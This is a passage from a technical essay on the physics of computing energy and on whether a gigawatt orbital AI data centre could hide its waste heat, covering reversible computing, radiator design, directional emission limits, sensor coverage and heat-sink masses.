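NVIDIA's GB300 rack, a leading AI computer of 2025, has a rated peak of about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on four-bit numbers. TechSpot (2026) gives its power as 140 kilowatts, which works out at 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Its 2026 successor, Vera Rubin, has a rated peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If a version for orbit reached that rate on 120 kilowatts, each operation would take 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, though the computer might have to run more slowly to stay within that power. Real programs rarely keep every part of a chip busy, so the energy per useful operation is higher than these peak ratings imply. A round figure of 10⁻¹³ joules per operation is accurate enough to compare chips with the limit.

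That is 35 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, but each arithmetic operation erases many bits. Even a four-bit multiplication passes through many logic gates, and most ordinary gates discard information. If each operation erases about 100 bits, its minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and today's chips use about 350,000 times that.

Ordinary chips can't close the whole gap, because their signals have to stand out from thermal noise. In a simple model, random thermal motion flips a signal of energy E with probability e^(−E/kT). On today's chips the example facility performs about 10²² operations per second, or 10²⁴ gate switchings if each operation uses 100 gates. To keep faults down to one every ten seconds, each signal needs about 58 kT of energy, 83 times the Landauer limit. An ordinary chip turns this energy into heat at every switching. On these assumptions each operation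 releases at least 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so conventional hardware could improve by at most a factor of about 4,000. Error correction might raise that limit somewhat, but larger savings require a machine that recovers its signal energy and doesn't discard information.

### Reversible computing

Reversible computing is an attempt to do both, using logic that has to preserve enough information to run backwards. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the gate loses an average of 1.19 bits if all four pairs are equally likely. A Toffoli gate avoids this loss with three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up holding the result of the AND, and applying the gate again restores the original values.

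A long calculation built from such gates fills its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them at the end would bring the heat back. The physicist Charles Bennett found the way around this in 1973:

1. Run the calculation forwards and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the calculation backwards, which returns all the other memory to its starting state.

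Only the input and the answer remain. The method takes about twice as many steps and needs enough memory for all the intermediate results. A program can save memory by recomputing some of them, but this takes still more steps.

The circuits also have to return their electrical energy. A wire in a chip behaves like a small capacitor, which stores charge. If C is its capacitance and V the supply voltage, an ordinary chip charges it abruptly, turns ½CV² into heat in the process, and turns the other ½CV² into heat when it discharges the wire. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually over a time t. If the circuit's resistance is R and t is much longer than RC, the heat released is only

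E = (RC/t) CV².

Lowering the voltage just as gradually sends most of the stored energy back to the supply. If t is 100 times RC, a full cycle releases 2% as much heat as an ordinary one.

In this formula, heat per operation is proportional to speed, so a chip that runs a thousand times more slowly releases a thousandth of the heat per operation. The main drawback is that the owner needs a thousand times as many chips to finish the same work in the same time. In principle, running this slowly would cut the example facility's heat output from 1 GW to 1 MW, but the extra hardware has to get into space and would absorb sunlight.

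Transistors also leak current when they aren't switching. If leakage adds heat in proportion to the time t an operation takes, the total heat per operation is a/t + bt, where a and b depend on the design. This is smallest when t = √(a/b), and running any slower produces more heat. The power supply also has to take back the energy the circuit returns and deliver it again with very little loss. A complete system that recovers half its energy halves its heat, but a thousandfold reduction requires 99.9% recovery. The start-up Vaire Computing is developing reversible chips, with data centres among the intended uses.

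Errors also add to the heat a computer has to shed. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, notes that reversible computing might get below the Landauer limit but that the machine would still have to dispose of the entropy its errors create. Suppose one operation in a million goes wrong. Identifying which one takes about 20 bits, which the machine eventually has to erase. The minimum heat from erasing them is about 50,000 times less than from erasing one bit in each of the million operations. The Landauer limit is therefore not an absolute minimum for a computation, but getting below it takes slow circuits, a lot of hardware and very few errors.

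### Computing with the light of a star

Wright's paper asks what the largest possible computers could do. It considers Dyson spheres, hypothetical swarms of collectors that capture most of a star's light. Such a swarm cannot store a meaningful share of the energy it receives, so in the long run it must radiate everything it absorbs. For a shell of radius R around a star of radius R* and surface temperature T*, this fixes the temperature of the outer surface:

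T = T* √(R*/R).

At 1 AU from the Sun the formula gives 394 K. A colder shell has to be larger.

The rate of computing follows from entropy. Light from the star brings some entropy in, the shell's infrared light carries more out, and the difference is what the computers may generate. Radiation of power P from a blackbody at temperature T carries entropy at a rate of 4P/3T. With L for the star's luminosity, the maximum number of bit erasures per second is

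r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*).

The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest fraction of heat that an engine running between two temperatures can turn into work. For the Sun and a shell at 1 AU, r is about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ per second.

The plain Landauer limit applies to the example facility, although the factor of 4/3 seems to lower it by a quarter. Wright explains that the machine could in principle release some of its heat at lower effective temperatures than that of its surface. An ordinary radiator does not gain this advantage, because the extra entropy arises as its surface emits light into empty space.

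Making a shell larger and colder adds little computing. Since r grows as the square root of R and area grows as the square of R, doubling a shell's area and mass adds only about 19% to its computing. The same rule applies to the example facility at the Landauer limit. Cooling its radiators from 300 K to 150 K would take 16 times the area and allow twice as many erasures per joule. Wright concludes that an owner short of material would get more computing from each kilogram by building hot and close to the star, where the stronger sunlight outweighs the lower efficiency. For a single satellite doing work that ends as heat, the best distance is only about 1.6 times the star's radius.

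A well-known proposal called the Matrioshka brain nests several shells so that each one runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright shows that at the Landauer limit this gains nothing. With an inner shell at T₁ and an outer one at T₂, their computing rates are proportional to

(1/T₁ − 1/T*) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T*.

The inner temperature cancels, which leaves exactly what the outer shell could have done alone.

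For hardware far above the limit, like today's, the amount of computing depends instead on how much work the machine can extract, and it can extract work from the same energy more than once. Wright calculates that five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K could together do work equal to 3.56 times the star's output. Each shell still passes on all the energy it receives, so an outside observer sees the same total heat.

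The example facility could shed less heat this way. An ideal engine running between 300 K and 150 K could turn half of the computers' heat back into electricity, so the facility would draw only 500 megawatts from outside and radiate the same amount. But it would need about 17 square kilometres of one-sided radiator instead of 2.2. The engine would recover 29% of the heat under the more realistic efficiency formula that Wright also uses. Either way, the reduction is too small to hide a gigawatt facility.

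A swarm of collectors around a star would be much easier to detect by its waste heat than by the starlight it blocks. According to the formula in Wright and Zackrisson's earlier paper with Lisse, a swarm that turned 1% of a Sun-like star's light into heat at 300 K would dim the star by 1% in visible light but make it look about 70 times brighter at long infrared wavelengths.

### Data centres designed for orbit

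The designs that companies plan to launch are much smaller, and none is meant to be hidden. SpaceX's first model, AI1, is a satellite 20 metres tall with a 70-metre wingspan. Reports give its power as either 120 or 150 kilowatts. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists 120 as the average for the computers and 150 as the peak. Quartz (2026) adds that the solar panels are rated at 150 kilowatts in total. At peak the computers would use all of that, leaving nothing for pumps and lasers, so the peak presumably lasts only for short periods. The average is the figure to use for heat over months and years.

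Notebookcheck reports a radiator area of 110 square metres for AI1. SpaceX's page doesn't give the radiators' temperature, but we can estimate it with the Stefan-Boltzmann law. If the panels emit from both sides, 92% as well as a blackbody, they must be at about 320 K (47 °C) to shed 120 kilowatts and 338 K (65 °C) to shed 150. Absorbed sunlight would raise these temperatures a little. If the 110 square metres were the entire emitting surface, shedding the average load of 120 kilowatts would require 107 °C, which is too hot for the chips without a heat pump between them and the radiators. AI1's radiators are therefore probably two-sided and about 20 degrees warmer than those of the example facility. Tom's Hardware compares them with the International Space Station's, which shed roughly 70 kilowatts from 422 square metres. AI1 would shed more than six times as much per square metre.

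Forethought's analysis explains why designers want warm radiators. Its formula for the heat that one square metre of two-sided panel can shed near the Earth is

P = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(aS + σT_E⁴).

The first term is the panel's own emission, with ε = 0.92 for white paint. The second is direct sunlight, of which the paint absorbs a share α = 0.09, with S = 1,366 watts per square metre. The last covers sunlight reflected by the Earth (a = 0.3) and the Earth's infrared emission at T_E = 253 K. F, set at 0.25, accounts for how much of the panel's view the Earth fills. The result is 633 watts per square metre at 20 °C and 866 at 40 °C. Forethought puts the maximum coolant temperature at 40 to 60 °C, because current chips slow down at about 85 °C and have to be warmer than the coolant.

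The last term is wrong. The paint absorbs 9% of sunlight, but a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, so it takes in about 92% of the infrared coming from Earth. Correcting this lowers the figure at 20 °C from 633 to about 585 watts. But Forethought also assumes full sunlight on one face, and turning the panel edge-on to the Sun would gain back 123 watts. Neither change affects the conclusion that cooling is manageable.

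Radiator weight has been the more common worry. The space station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, and at that rate the example facility would need 77,000 tonnes of radiators. Forethought expects carbon-fibre panels to shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the weight to between 2,800 and 5,700 tonnes. NASA has tested carbon-composite panels on the ground, but nobody has flown such radiators at the necessary scale. In Forethought's main scenarios, radiators are only 2 to 5% of the total cost, so there is no strong commercial reason to reduce waste heat. The same analysis describes orbital data centres as hard to steal data from but unusually easy to observe and destroy.

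The solar panels give off more heat than the computers. Quartz gives their output as 250 watts per square metre, so 150 kilowatts takes 600 square metres of panel. Sunlight delivers about 820 kilowatts to that area. If the panels absorb 90% of it, they radiate nearly 600 kilowatts as infrared light without converting it to electricity. A solar-powered version of the example facility would need four square kilometres of such panels and would radiate nearly 5 GW in total, making it detectable at more than twice the distance calculated from the computers' power alone.

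Packing the electronics more tightly does not reduce the heat. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the first Starmind satellite would use an adapted Vera Rubin system. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) describes the enclosure for orbit that NVIDIA presented in December. It holds 72 graphics processors and 36 central processors, the same as the rack on the ground, and NVIDIA is aiming for a third of that rack's mass and volume. The radiators stay the same size unless the chips draw less power or run hotter.

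About 8,300 AI1 satellites would match the example facility's 1 GW. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts the full constellation of a million satellites at 120 GW.

### What a given amount of heat buys

An owner who wants to be hard to find can decide how much heat to release, then calculate how much computing that allows. Each thousandfold cut in power shortens the detection range by a factor of about 32.

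In five years, the example facility can do about 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations on today's chips. With only 1 MW, the same work would take 5,000 years on today's chips, or five years on hardware a thousand times more efficient. At the Landauer limit, with 100 erasures per operation, it would take about 14 years with 1 kW, but no conventional chip can reach that efficiency.

The table shows operations per second at each power. The assumptions are 10⁻¹³ joules per operation for today's chips and a temperature of 300 K for the limit. The table excludes heat from solar panels or any other power source. The values in the last column would be 100 times larger for single bit erasures instead of arithmetic operations.

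| Power of the computers | Today's chips | Thousandfold better hardware | Landauer limit, 100 erasures per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10²¹ |
| 1 MW | 10¹⁹ | 10²² | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 GW | 10²² | 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |

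## Radiators that send heat in one direction

An owner who cannot reduce the facility's heat can still choose where to send it. The simplest way is to use flat radiators and turn their edges toward the observer. An observer at an angle v above or below a panel's plane sees a fraction sin v of its area, so the detection range is proportional to √(sin v).

ToughSF's ranges for a warship with tilted radiators are all a thousand times too short. The table corrects them and adds the example facility. The new figures come from the 13.4 formula, which assumes a sensor that can detect 10⁻¹⁶ W/m².

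| Angle from the panel's plane | Warship, as published | Warship, corrected | Example facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 130,000 km | 132 million km (0.9 AU) | 1.6 AU |
| 10° | 418,000 km | 417 million km (2.8 AU) | 5 AU |
| 30° | 707,000 km | 707 million km (4.7 AU) | 8.4 AU |
| 60° | 0.93 million km | 930 million km (6.2 AU) | 11 AU |
| 90° (face-on) | 1 million km | 1 billion km (6.7 AU) | 12 AU |

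ToughSF concludes that the method is extremely effective at low angles. After the correction, however, a warship seen one degree from edge-on is still detectable from almost as far away as the Sun is from the Earth. The angle must be less than 0.6 degrees to cut the detection range to a tenth of its face-on value, and only 1% of the sky is that close to the radiators' plane.

An owner can do better than chance, because most telescopes stay near the plane of the Earth's orbit. Panels that lie flat in this plane keep their edges toward the Sun and those telescopes throughout the year without turning. Even so, an observer 1 AU away would detect the facility once the observer was about 0.4 degrees, or a million kilometres, above or below the plane. A telescope in an orbit tilted by one degree gets more than twice that far from the plane.

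A radiator panel insulated on one face looks dark from half the sky. Tow (2026), in *Dragonflies With Railguns*, an essay on realistic space warships, suggests radiators that emit into one hemisphere and concludes that they make the problem more manageable but don't solve it. To observers on the warm side, such a panel looks twice as bright as a two-sided one that sheds the same heat.

A directional radiator hides the computers' gigawatt of waste heat, but not the about 4 GW from the solar panels, which have to face the Sun. It is therefore worth building only if the power comes from a source whose waste heat it can also direct, such as a reactor.

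### How wide the aperture has to be

To darken more than half the sky, the owner has to put mirrors or lenses in front of the radiator. The limit on what they can do comes from etendue, which combines the area that light passes through with the spread of its directions. For light that leaves an opening of area A in a cone of half-angle θ, the etendue is

E = A ∫ cos θ′ dΩ = πA sin²θ.

The cosine is there because a slanting ray sees a foreshortened opening. A bare flat radiator of area a emits into a full hemisphere, so θ is 90° and its etendue is πa. Optics that neither absorb nor scatter light leave the etendue unchanged, so

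A sin²θ = a.

No mirror design can get around this limit without violating the second law of thermodynamics. Suppose a distant black object at 300 K exactly fills the beam of a radiator at the same temperature. The radiator sends the object power σT⁴a, and the object sends back σT⁴A sin²θ through the same opening. If A were smaller than the limit, the radiator would lose more power than it received, and heat would flow between two bodies at the same temperature without any work being done.

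The same limit applies to solar power, where the light travels the other way. *The Concentration Limit for Solar Cells Based on Entropy Production* (2012) gives the solid angle of incoming sunlight as 6.85 × 10⁻⁵ steradians, so mirrors can concentrate it at most about 46,000 times. At a higher concentration, an absorber could become hotter than the Sun, as *Réflexions sur la puissance motrice du Soleil* (2026) points out.

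The example facility has 2.2 million square metres of radiator. A beam that covers 1% of the sky has a half-angle of 11.5 degrees, so sin²θ is about 0.04 and the aperture must be 55 square kilometres, or a square 7.4 kilometres on a side. A beam of 0.0001 steradians has a half-angle of 0.32 degrees and needs an aperture of about 68,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of the Republic of Ireland.

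*Life under a black sun* (Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala, 2016) applies the same rule to a planet that dumps its waste heat into a black hole. If the black hole looks as large as the Sun does from the Earth, ideal concentrators covering an entire Earth-sized planet could direct heat into it from a radiator of only 2,760 square kilometres.

The same limit applies to newer kinds of optics. *Etendue and Radiance Conservation in Transformation Optics* (2025) calculates that it holds even for ideal passive devices made of materials that steer light as if space were stretched. *Why optics needs thickness* (2022) proves a version for light as a wave, which is that optics cannot reduce the number of modes (independent patterns in which light can travel). The facility's radiator fills roughly 10¹⁷ modes at a wavelength of 10 micrometres, and the aperture has to pass all of them.

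Metasurfaces, which are patterned at scales smaller than the wavelength of the light, can also send heat in a chosen direction without a mirror. *Imprinting topology on thermal light* (2026) simulates a surface that confines its emission at 4 micrometres to a range of about 0.75 degrees. *Thermal Holography with Nonlocal Metasurfaces* (2026) reports measurements on a surface that can steer and focus its emission, with a peak of 60% of what a blackbody would emit.

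A directional radiator can't emit more in any direction than a blackbody at the same temperature, so it saves no area. The narrower the cone it emits into, the less heat each square metre sheds. It must also control direction across the whole thermal spectrum, and *Broadband directional thermal emission with anisothermal microsources* (2025) notes that the usual methods control only narrow bands. For a body at 300 K, controlling only wavelengths shorter than 4 micrometres would affect just 0.2% of the emitted power.

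The facility is easier to detect from inside the beam than it would be if it radiated in all directions. With the sensor that ToughSF considers realistic, an observer in the 1% beam could detect it from 190 AU instead of 19. In the beam of 0.0001 steradians, the range is 6,700 AU, or a tenth of a light-year. Narrowing the beam therefore enlarges the volume of space from which the facility is detectable, tenfold for the 1% beam. But nearly all the added volume lies beyond the planets, where there may be no observers.

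### A ship with mirrored cones

The most detailed public argument about this idea is in the comments of Naval Gazing's *Open Thread 44* (2020). The commenter DampOctopus described a disc-shaped ship that travels from the asteroid Vesta to Earth with its edge to the Sun. Winston cones (funnel-shaped mirrors that come close to the etendue limit) cover one face, and light guides connect them to a radiator inside. The ship's other surfaces are black and at 2.7 K, the temperature of the background.

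The ship's reactor core is a gas at 10,000 K, and its tungsten radiator runs at 3,695 K, just below tungsten's melting point. On an 810-day trip with a small ion engine, the ship could confine its heat to a cone of 0.0001 steradians.

The ship can do this with a small aperture because its radiator is so hot. A surface at 3,695 K emits 23,000 times as much heat per square metre as one at 300 K, so it needs only 1/23,000 of the aperture area to emit the same heat in the same beam. Computer chips cannot run anywhere near that temperature. At the ship's 10 kilograms per square metre, the cones for the example facility would weigh 550,000 tonnes for the 1% beam and 680 million tonnes for the narrow one.

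The blog's host, who writes as "bean", replied that the outside of the ship would never cool to 2.7 K. If 1% of the disc's surface absorbs sunlight near the Earth and the heat spreads evenly, the whole surface must emit 10 watts per square metre, which requires a temperature of 115 K.

The 1% is a guess, but a better design would not get far below it without a sunshade. The Sun is half a degree wide, so even when a disc at 1 AU is edge-on, half of the Sun shines on each face at a grazing angle. Each face receives a calculated 1.3 watts per square metre, enough to keep a black disc at 70 K.

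This objection is more serious for the example facility than for the ship because the facility's aperture is so large. At 115 K, the two faces of the 55-square-kilometre disc would emit 1.1 GW in all directions, slightly more than the heat the disc was meant to hide. At 70 K, the larger disc would emit over 180 GW. The light would peak at 25 to 41 micrometres, which NEO Surveyor does not cover, but a telescope built for those wavelengths could detect it.

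DampOctopus proposed reshaping the hull into a cylinder pointing at the Sun, with a tilted mirror over the sunward end. The reflected sunlight would leave in a cone only half a degree wide, which the captain could aim inside the heat beam. DampOctopus first assumed the mirror would reflect more than 99.9% of sunlight, then corrected this to about 98%, because better mirrors work only in narrow bands of wavelengths.

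The correction also matters for the cones. If their mirrors absorb 2% of the facility's infrared light, they take in 20 MW of heat. If the mirrors radiate that heat evenly, ToughSF's sensor could detect the facility from 2.7 AU away, outside the beam. Keeping the mirrors at 50 K by pumping the heat back to the radiators would take at least 100 MW. To keep a surface at 2.7 K, even an ideal pump would need 110 watts for each watt it moved to a 300 K radiator. bean expected this to end in a "Red Queen's race", the same problem that defeats a refrigerated shell.

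Another commenter, Lambert, objected that mirrors cannot confine long wavelengths. Light spreads after passing through an opening not much wider than its wavelength, so an array of radio telescopes on the far side of the Moon might detect the radiation that leaks around the cones. DampOctopus answered that a radiator's brightness at long wavelengths is only proportional to its temperature, and that at wavelengths of a metre or more the ship's radiator would be only about ten times as bright as the sky.

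Lambert's objection matters little for the example facility. A blackbody at 300 K emits about 0.5% of its power at wavelengths beyond 100 micrometres and less than a hundred-thousandth beyond one millimetre. Cones with openings several centimetres wide would keep most of this long-wavelength power in the beam.

bean also thought that a ship taking more than two years would arrive after the war was over. DampOctopus then recalculated for a trip of 150 days and got a beam of 0.02 steradians, still only 0.16% of the sky. At this point bean called it "by far and away the best argument I've seen for stealth". The concession was partial, since bean still considered the heat pumps far too optimistic and would have been happier with a hull at 120 to 150 K. A computer that stays where it is avoids the argument about travel time altogether.

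In March, bean raised another way to find such a ship, by watching for stars that go dark as it passes in front of them. A commenter named AlexT put the odds of this at about 1 in 10,000 for a ship 50 metres wide that crosses a quarter of the sky at a distance of 1 AU while observers monitor two million stars. AlexT's numbers actually give 1 in 3,000. The odds grow with the object's width. On the same assumptions, an aperture 7.4 kilometres wide would have almost a 5% chance of covering a star, and one 261 kilometres wide would cover one or two. The observers would see only brief, unrepeated dips in brightness, and a disc seen edge-on would cause fewer of them.

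### The radiator in a waste basket

Engineers had considered directional radiators for real satellites decades earlier. Hafemeister (1989), in *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space*, examined whether observers could verify a ban on reactors in Earth orbit. One possible way to cheat was a "radiator in a waste basket", an idea from General Atomics, an American nuclear company. A thermal barrier would surround the reactor except on one side, so the heat would leave in a cone about 90 degrees wide.

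The design belonged to a family of small reactors called STAR-C. According to *Space Solar Power Review Vol 10 Num 1 1991* (1991), the core of such a reactor radiates heat to devices that convert about 14% of it directly into electricity. Heat pipes carry the rest from the devices' cold side, at 1,000 K, to a radiator around the reactor. Hafemeister considered a version that supplies 6 kilowatts of electricity. At 14% efficiency, it would have to shed about 37 kilowatts of heat. An ideal radiator at 1,000 K would need an area of only 0.65 square metres to do this.

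Hafemeister listed four ways to find it:

1. Satellites in higher orbits would pass through the beam and detect the infrared light.
2. A directional radiator is less efficient, so the satellite's cross-section would grow about tenfold, and telescopes could see this in visible light.
3. The reactor also emits gamma rays, which nobody can confine to one direction.
4. A rocket or a space shuttle could go up and inspect the satellite from close by.

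The tenfold growth in area is five times what physics requires. A cone 90 degrees wide has a half-angle of 45 degrees, for which sin²θ is one half, so an ideal design would only double the radiator's area. If the example facility's optics fell short of the ideal by the same factor, the aperture for the 1% beam would be almost 17 kilometres on a side instead of 7.4.

Gamma rays would reveal the facility only if it ran on a reactor, and then only at fairly short range. Close inspection becomes a threat once somebody has a reason to go there. An oversized aperture is a more general problem because it reflects sunlight and blocks starlight at any temperature.

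### Pumping the heat into a hotter beam

A computer could also use a hot radiator like the one in DampOctopus's ship, raising the temperature of its waste heat before releasing it. Blain (2024), *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia–2MASS-selected stars?*, proposes this for Dyson spheres. The paper argues that several candidate Dyson spheres were probably distant galaxies. It adds that a civilisation able to build a Dyson sphere could also hide it, using heat engines to cool most of the structure and send the hotter exhaust away from anybody who might be watching.

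Blain does not give the energy cost, but thermodynamics sets a minimum. An ideal heat pump that takes power P from chips at temperature T₁ and releases it at T₂ needs additional power

W = P (T₂/T₁ − 1).

The exhaust then carries P × T₂/T₁ in total. Since each square metre of radiator emits σT₂⁴, the aperture for a given beam is

A = P / (σ T₁ T₂³ sin²θ).

Doubling the exhaust temperature therefore doubles the heat but cuts the aperture to an eighth. The figures below are for the example facility, with its chips cooled to 300 K.

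| Exhaust temperature | Power for an ideal pump | Heat in the beam | Side of aperture, 1% of the sky | Side of aperture, 0.0001 steradians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | none | 1 GW | 7.4 km | 261 km |
| 600 K | 1 GW | 2 GW | 2.6 km | 92 km |
| 1,000 K | 2.3 GW | 3.3 GW | 1.2 km | 43 km |
| 3,000 K | 9 GW | 10 GW | 0.23 km | 8.3 km |

Real pumps need more power than this, and the power plant adds its own waste heat. The scheme does not work with solar panels, because pumping the heat to 600 K would take another gigawatt of electricity and add about 4 GW of heat from the panels, which the beam does not hide. It could make sense for a wide beam if the power came from a reactor that runs hot enough.

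The hotter a Dyson sphere's exhaust, the less computing the sphere can do. Blain suggests that the exhaust could match the colours of a star, so that the sphere would look like an unusually bright star from some directions. But by Wright's formula for computing at the Landauer limit, the number of operations is proportional to 1/T − 1/T*, where T is the temperature of the exhaust and T* that of the star. A sphere around the Sun with an exhaust at 3,000 K could do about 7% of the computing it could do at 394 K, and with an exhaust as hot as the Sun it could do none.

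Blain's builders also have an advantage over the facility's owner, because the observers they worry about live near other stars, which lie in known directions and take up a tiny part of the sky. The owner has to hide from sensors within the solar system, which could be almost anywhere.

A one-sided exhaust also pushes the machine, because light carries momentum. A narrow beam of power P exerts a force P/c, where c is the speed of light. Blain calculates that a Sun-like star whose entire output left in one direction would reach 20 kilometres per second after a billion years and suggests two opposite exhausts to cancel the thrust.

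This effect has confused spacecraft trackers before. Pioneer 10 and 11, two NASA probes from the 1970s, slowed down slightly more than gravity could explain. *Study of the Pioneer Anomaly* (2009) pointed out that about 65 watts of directed radiation would account for the difference, and the probes' generators gave off as much as 2,500 watts of heat. Turyshev, Toth and colleagues built a detailed thermal model of Pioneer 10 in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly* (2012). Uneven heat emission accounted for about 80% of the anomaly, and the remainder was within the margin of error.

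For the example facility, a narrow 1 GW beam would produce a force of 3.3 newtons. If the facility weighed only as much as the cones for the 1% beam, it would accelerate about seven times as much as the Pioneers did. An observer who had already listed the facility as an asteroid might find this acceleration suspicious. But it would be harder to measure than the Pioneers' acceleration, because NASA was in radio contact with the Pioneers.

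### Why a laser cannot carry the heat away

A laser makes a much narrower beam than any of these radiators, from a much smaller aperture. If the facility could turn its heat into laser light, it could aim the beam at an empty patch of sky. The obstacle is entropy. A machine at temperature T that gives off heat at a rate P must also shed entropy at a rate of at least P/T, which for the facility is 3.3 million watts per kelvin.

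Laser light carries almost none. Wiseman (2025), in *Entropy Flow of a Laser Beam*, derived the amount for an ideal laser:

S = k √(Nℓ),

where N is the number of photons per second and ℓ is the width of the beam's range of frequencies. For a good laser of 0.75 watts, this comes to about 10⁻¹² watts per kelvin. The same power as heat at 300 K carries 2.5 × 10⁻³, or 2.5 billion times as much. A machine that turned all its heat into laser light would make nearly all that entropy disappear, which the second law forbids.

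The etendue limit reflects the same requirement. An ideal laser puts all its light into a single mode, while thermal radiation at 300 K can carry the facility's entropy only by filling a huge number of modes. Wright notes that confining blackbody radiation to a smaller solid angle reduces the number of photons and modes in the same proportion, so the entropy per joule stays the same. Each square metre then radiates less energy and less entropy, so the owner needs a larger radiator.

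An engine can turn part of the heat into electricity for a laser if it can discharge the rest into something colder. With radiators at 150 K, an ideal engine could send half of the heat to the laser. The radiators would still emit the other half as heat, along with all the entropy, so the detection range outside the laser beam would shrink by only 29%.

Lasers can cool solids in laboratories, and *Solid-state Laser Cooling* (2025) describes the technique as a serious competitor to conventional ways of reaching very low temperatures. But a computer cooled this way would be brighter than before, because the outgoing light contains the laser's energy as well as the heat. The laser shines on the material from outside, and the material absorbs the light and emits light of slightly higher energy, taking the difference from its own heat. Ghonge, Kuno and Jankó (2023), in *Photoluminescent cooling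 with incoherent light*, explain that this works only if the light gains more entropy than the material loses. The light gains that entropy partly by spreading in many directions. They calculate that light from LEDs or filtered sunlight would cool almost as well as a laser, as long as it arrives from one direction.

### The odds that a sensor lies in the beam

A beam of waste heat hides the facility only from sensors outside the beam. After conceding that the ship was hard to see, bean asked how many sensors an opponent would need before the beam swept across one by accident. DampOctopus proposed mounting the cones on pivots so that the beam would always point the same way. John Schilling, whose calculation for the space shuttle had started much of the argument in the 1990s, later joined the thread and objected to relying on direction at all, because the enemy is never in just one place.

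If N sensors lie in random directions and the beam covers a fraction f of the sky, the chance that at least one of them is inside it is

p = 1 − (1 − f)^N.

For a 1% beam, 69 sensors give even odds. For a beam of 0.0001 steradians, it would take about 87,000.

Orbital motion improves the observers' chances. When a sensor and the facility travel around the Sun on the same orbit, the line between them turns through a full circle each year relative to the stars. If the owner points a beam of half-angle θ in a fixed direction chosen at random, the sensor passes through it within a year with probability sin θ, which is 20% for the 1% beam. The table applies this rule to every sensor and treats their paths as independent.

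| Beam | 10 sensors, at one moment | 100 sensors, at one moment | 10 sensors, over a year | 100 sensors, over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° wide (15% of the sky) | 79% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% of the sky | 10% | 63% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 steradians (0.16%) | 1.6% | 15% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 steradians (0.0008%) | 0.008% | 0.08% | 5% | 43% |

Later years add less, because sensors that stay on the same orbits retrace roughly the same paths. A sensor also has to be pointed the right way when it passes through the beam. Crossing the middle of the 1% beam takes 23 days, so even one telescope that needs ten days to search the sky would detect the facility. Crossing the narrowest beam takes 16 hours, so the same telescope would have only a 7% chance of detecting it. Burnside's four-hour sweep would be fast enough, and a very small telescope would be enough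 because the facility is so much brighter inside this beam.

An owner would choose the beam's direction to avoid sensors, however. Pointing it at right angles to the plane of the Earth's orbit keeps it away from every sensor near that plane all year round. The aperture then lies in the plane, edge-on to the Sun, and never has to turn. For a facility as heavy as the cones for the 1% beam, the recoil would shift the orbit only about 150 kilometres to one side of the plane.

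To detect this beam, an opponent needs sensors far above or below the plane. A sensor 5 AU directly above the Sun would be inside the 1% beam wherever the facility was on its orbit. No spacecraft can stay there, but one on a circular orbit over the Sun's poles at that distance would pass through that point every 11 years. For the narrowest beam, the corresponding height is 177 AU, much farther from the Sun than any planet.

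The owner also has to know where the sensors are, and Schilling expects that if stealth in space works at all, the sensors will be stealthy too. They need much less stealth than the facility does. ToughSF's sensor could detect a station that gives off one kilowatt from at most 2.8 million kilometres away, so an opponent could place several such stations on steep orbits without the owner noticing.

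## Storing heat, boiling it off, or spreading it over cold radiators

An owner who doesn't know where the sensors are can't rely on beaming heat away from them, and needs a machine that is dark from every side. The owner could store the heat on board, vent it in warmed gas, or radiate it from a surface almost as cold as the sky.

### Carried heat sinks

Hafemeister calculated what it would take to store the heat from a short pulse of power. In the 1980s, planners of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, considered reactors that would run in bursts to power rail guns, lasers and particle beams. A reactor that supplied 100 megawatts of electricity for 100 seconds at 10% efficiency would produce about 10¹¹ joules of waste heat, which about 300 tonnes of ice could absorb by melting.

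Warming a mass m by ΔT degrees absorbs mcΔT of heat, where c is the material's specific heat. Melting or boiling it absorbs mL, where L is the latent heat, the energy needed to break up the solid or liquid. For ice, L is 334 kilojoules per kilogram, enough to warm the same mass of water by 80 degrees. Melting is also better than warming for hiding heat, because the temperature stays the same until all the ice has melted. Hafemeister's 10¹¹ joules would warm 300 tonnes of water from 0 °C to about 80 °C, and a hull at that temperature would radiate 2.8 times as much as one at 0 °C.

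The example facility releases 10¹¹ joules every 100 seconds, so 300 tonnes of ice would hide its heat for less than two minutes. The table shows how much material the facility would need for longer periods. The figures for hydrogen and helium use heat capacities from ToughSF.

| Heat sink | Heat absorbed per kilogram | One hour at 1 GW | One year at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, warmed by 10 degrees | 42 kJ | 86,000 tonnes | 750 million tonnes |
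| Ice, melted | 334 kJ | 11,000 tonnes | 94 million tonnes |
| Liquid hydrogen, boiled | 446 kJ | 8,100 tonnes | 71 million tonnes |
| Liquid helium, boiled and warmed to 300 K | 1.6 MJ | 2,300 tonnes | 20 million tonnes |
| Ice, melted, warmed to 300 K and evaporated | 2.9 MJ | 1,250 tonnes | 11 million tonnes |
| Liquid hydrogen, boiled and warmed to 300 K | 4.4 MJ | 820 tonnes | 7 million tonnes |

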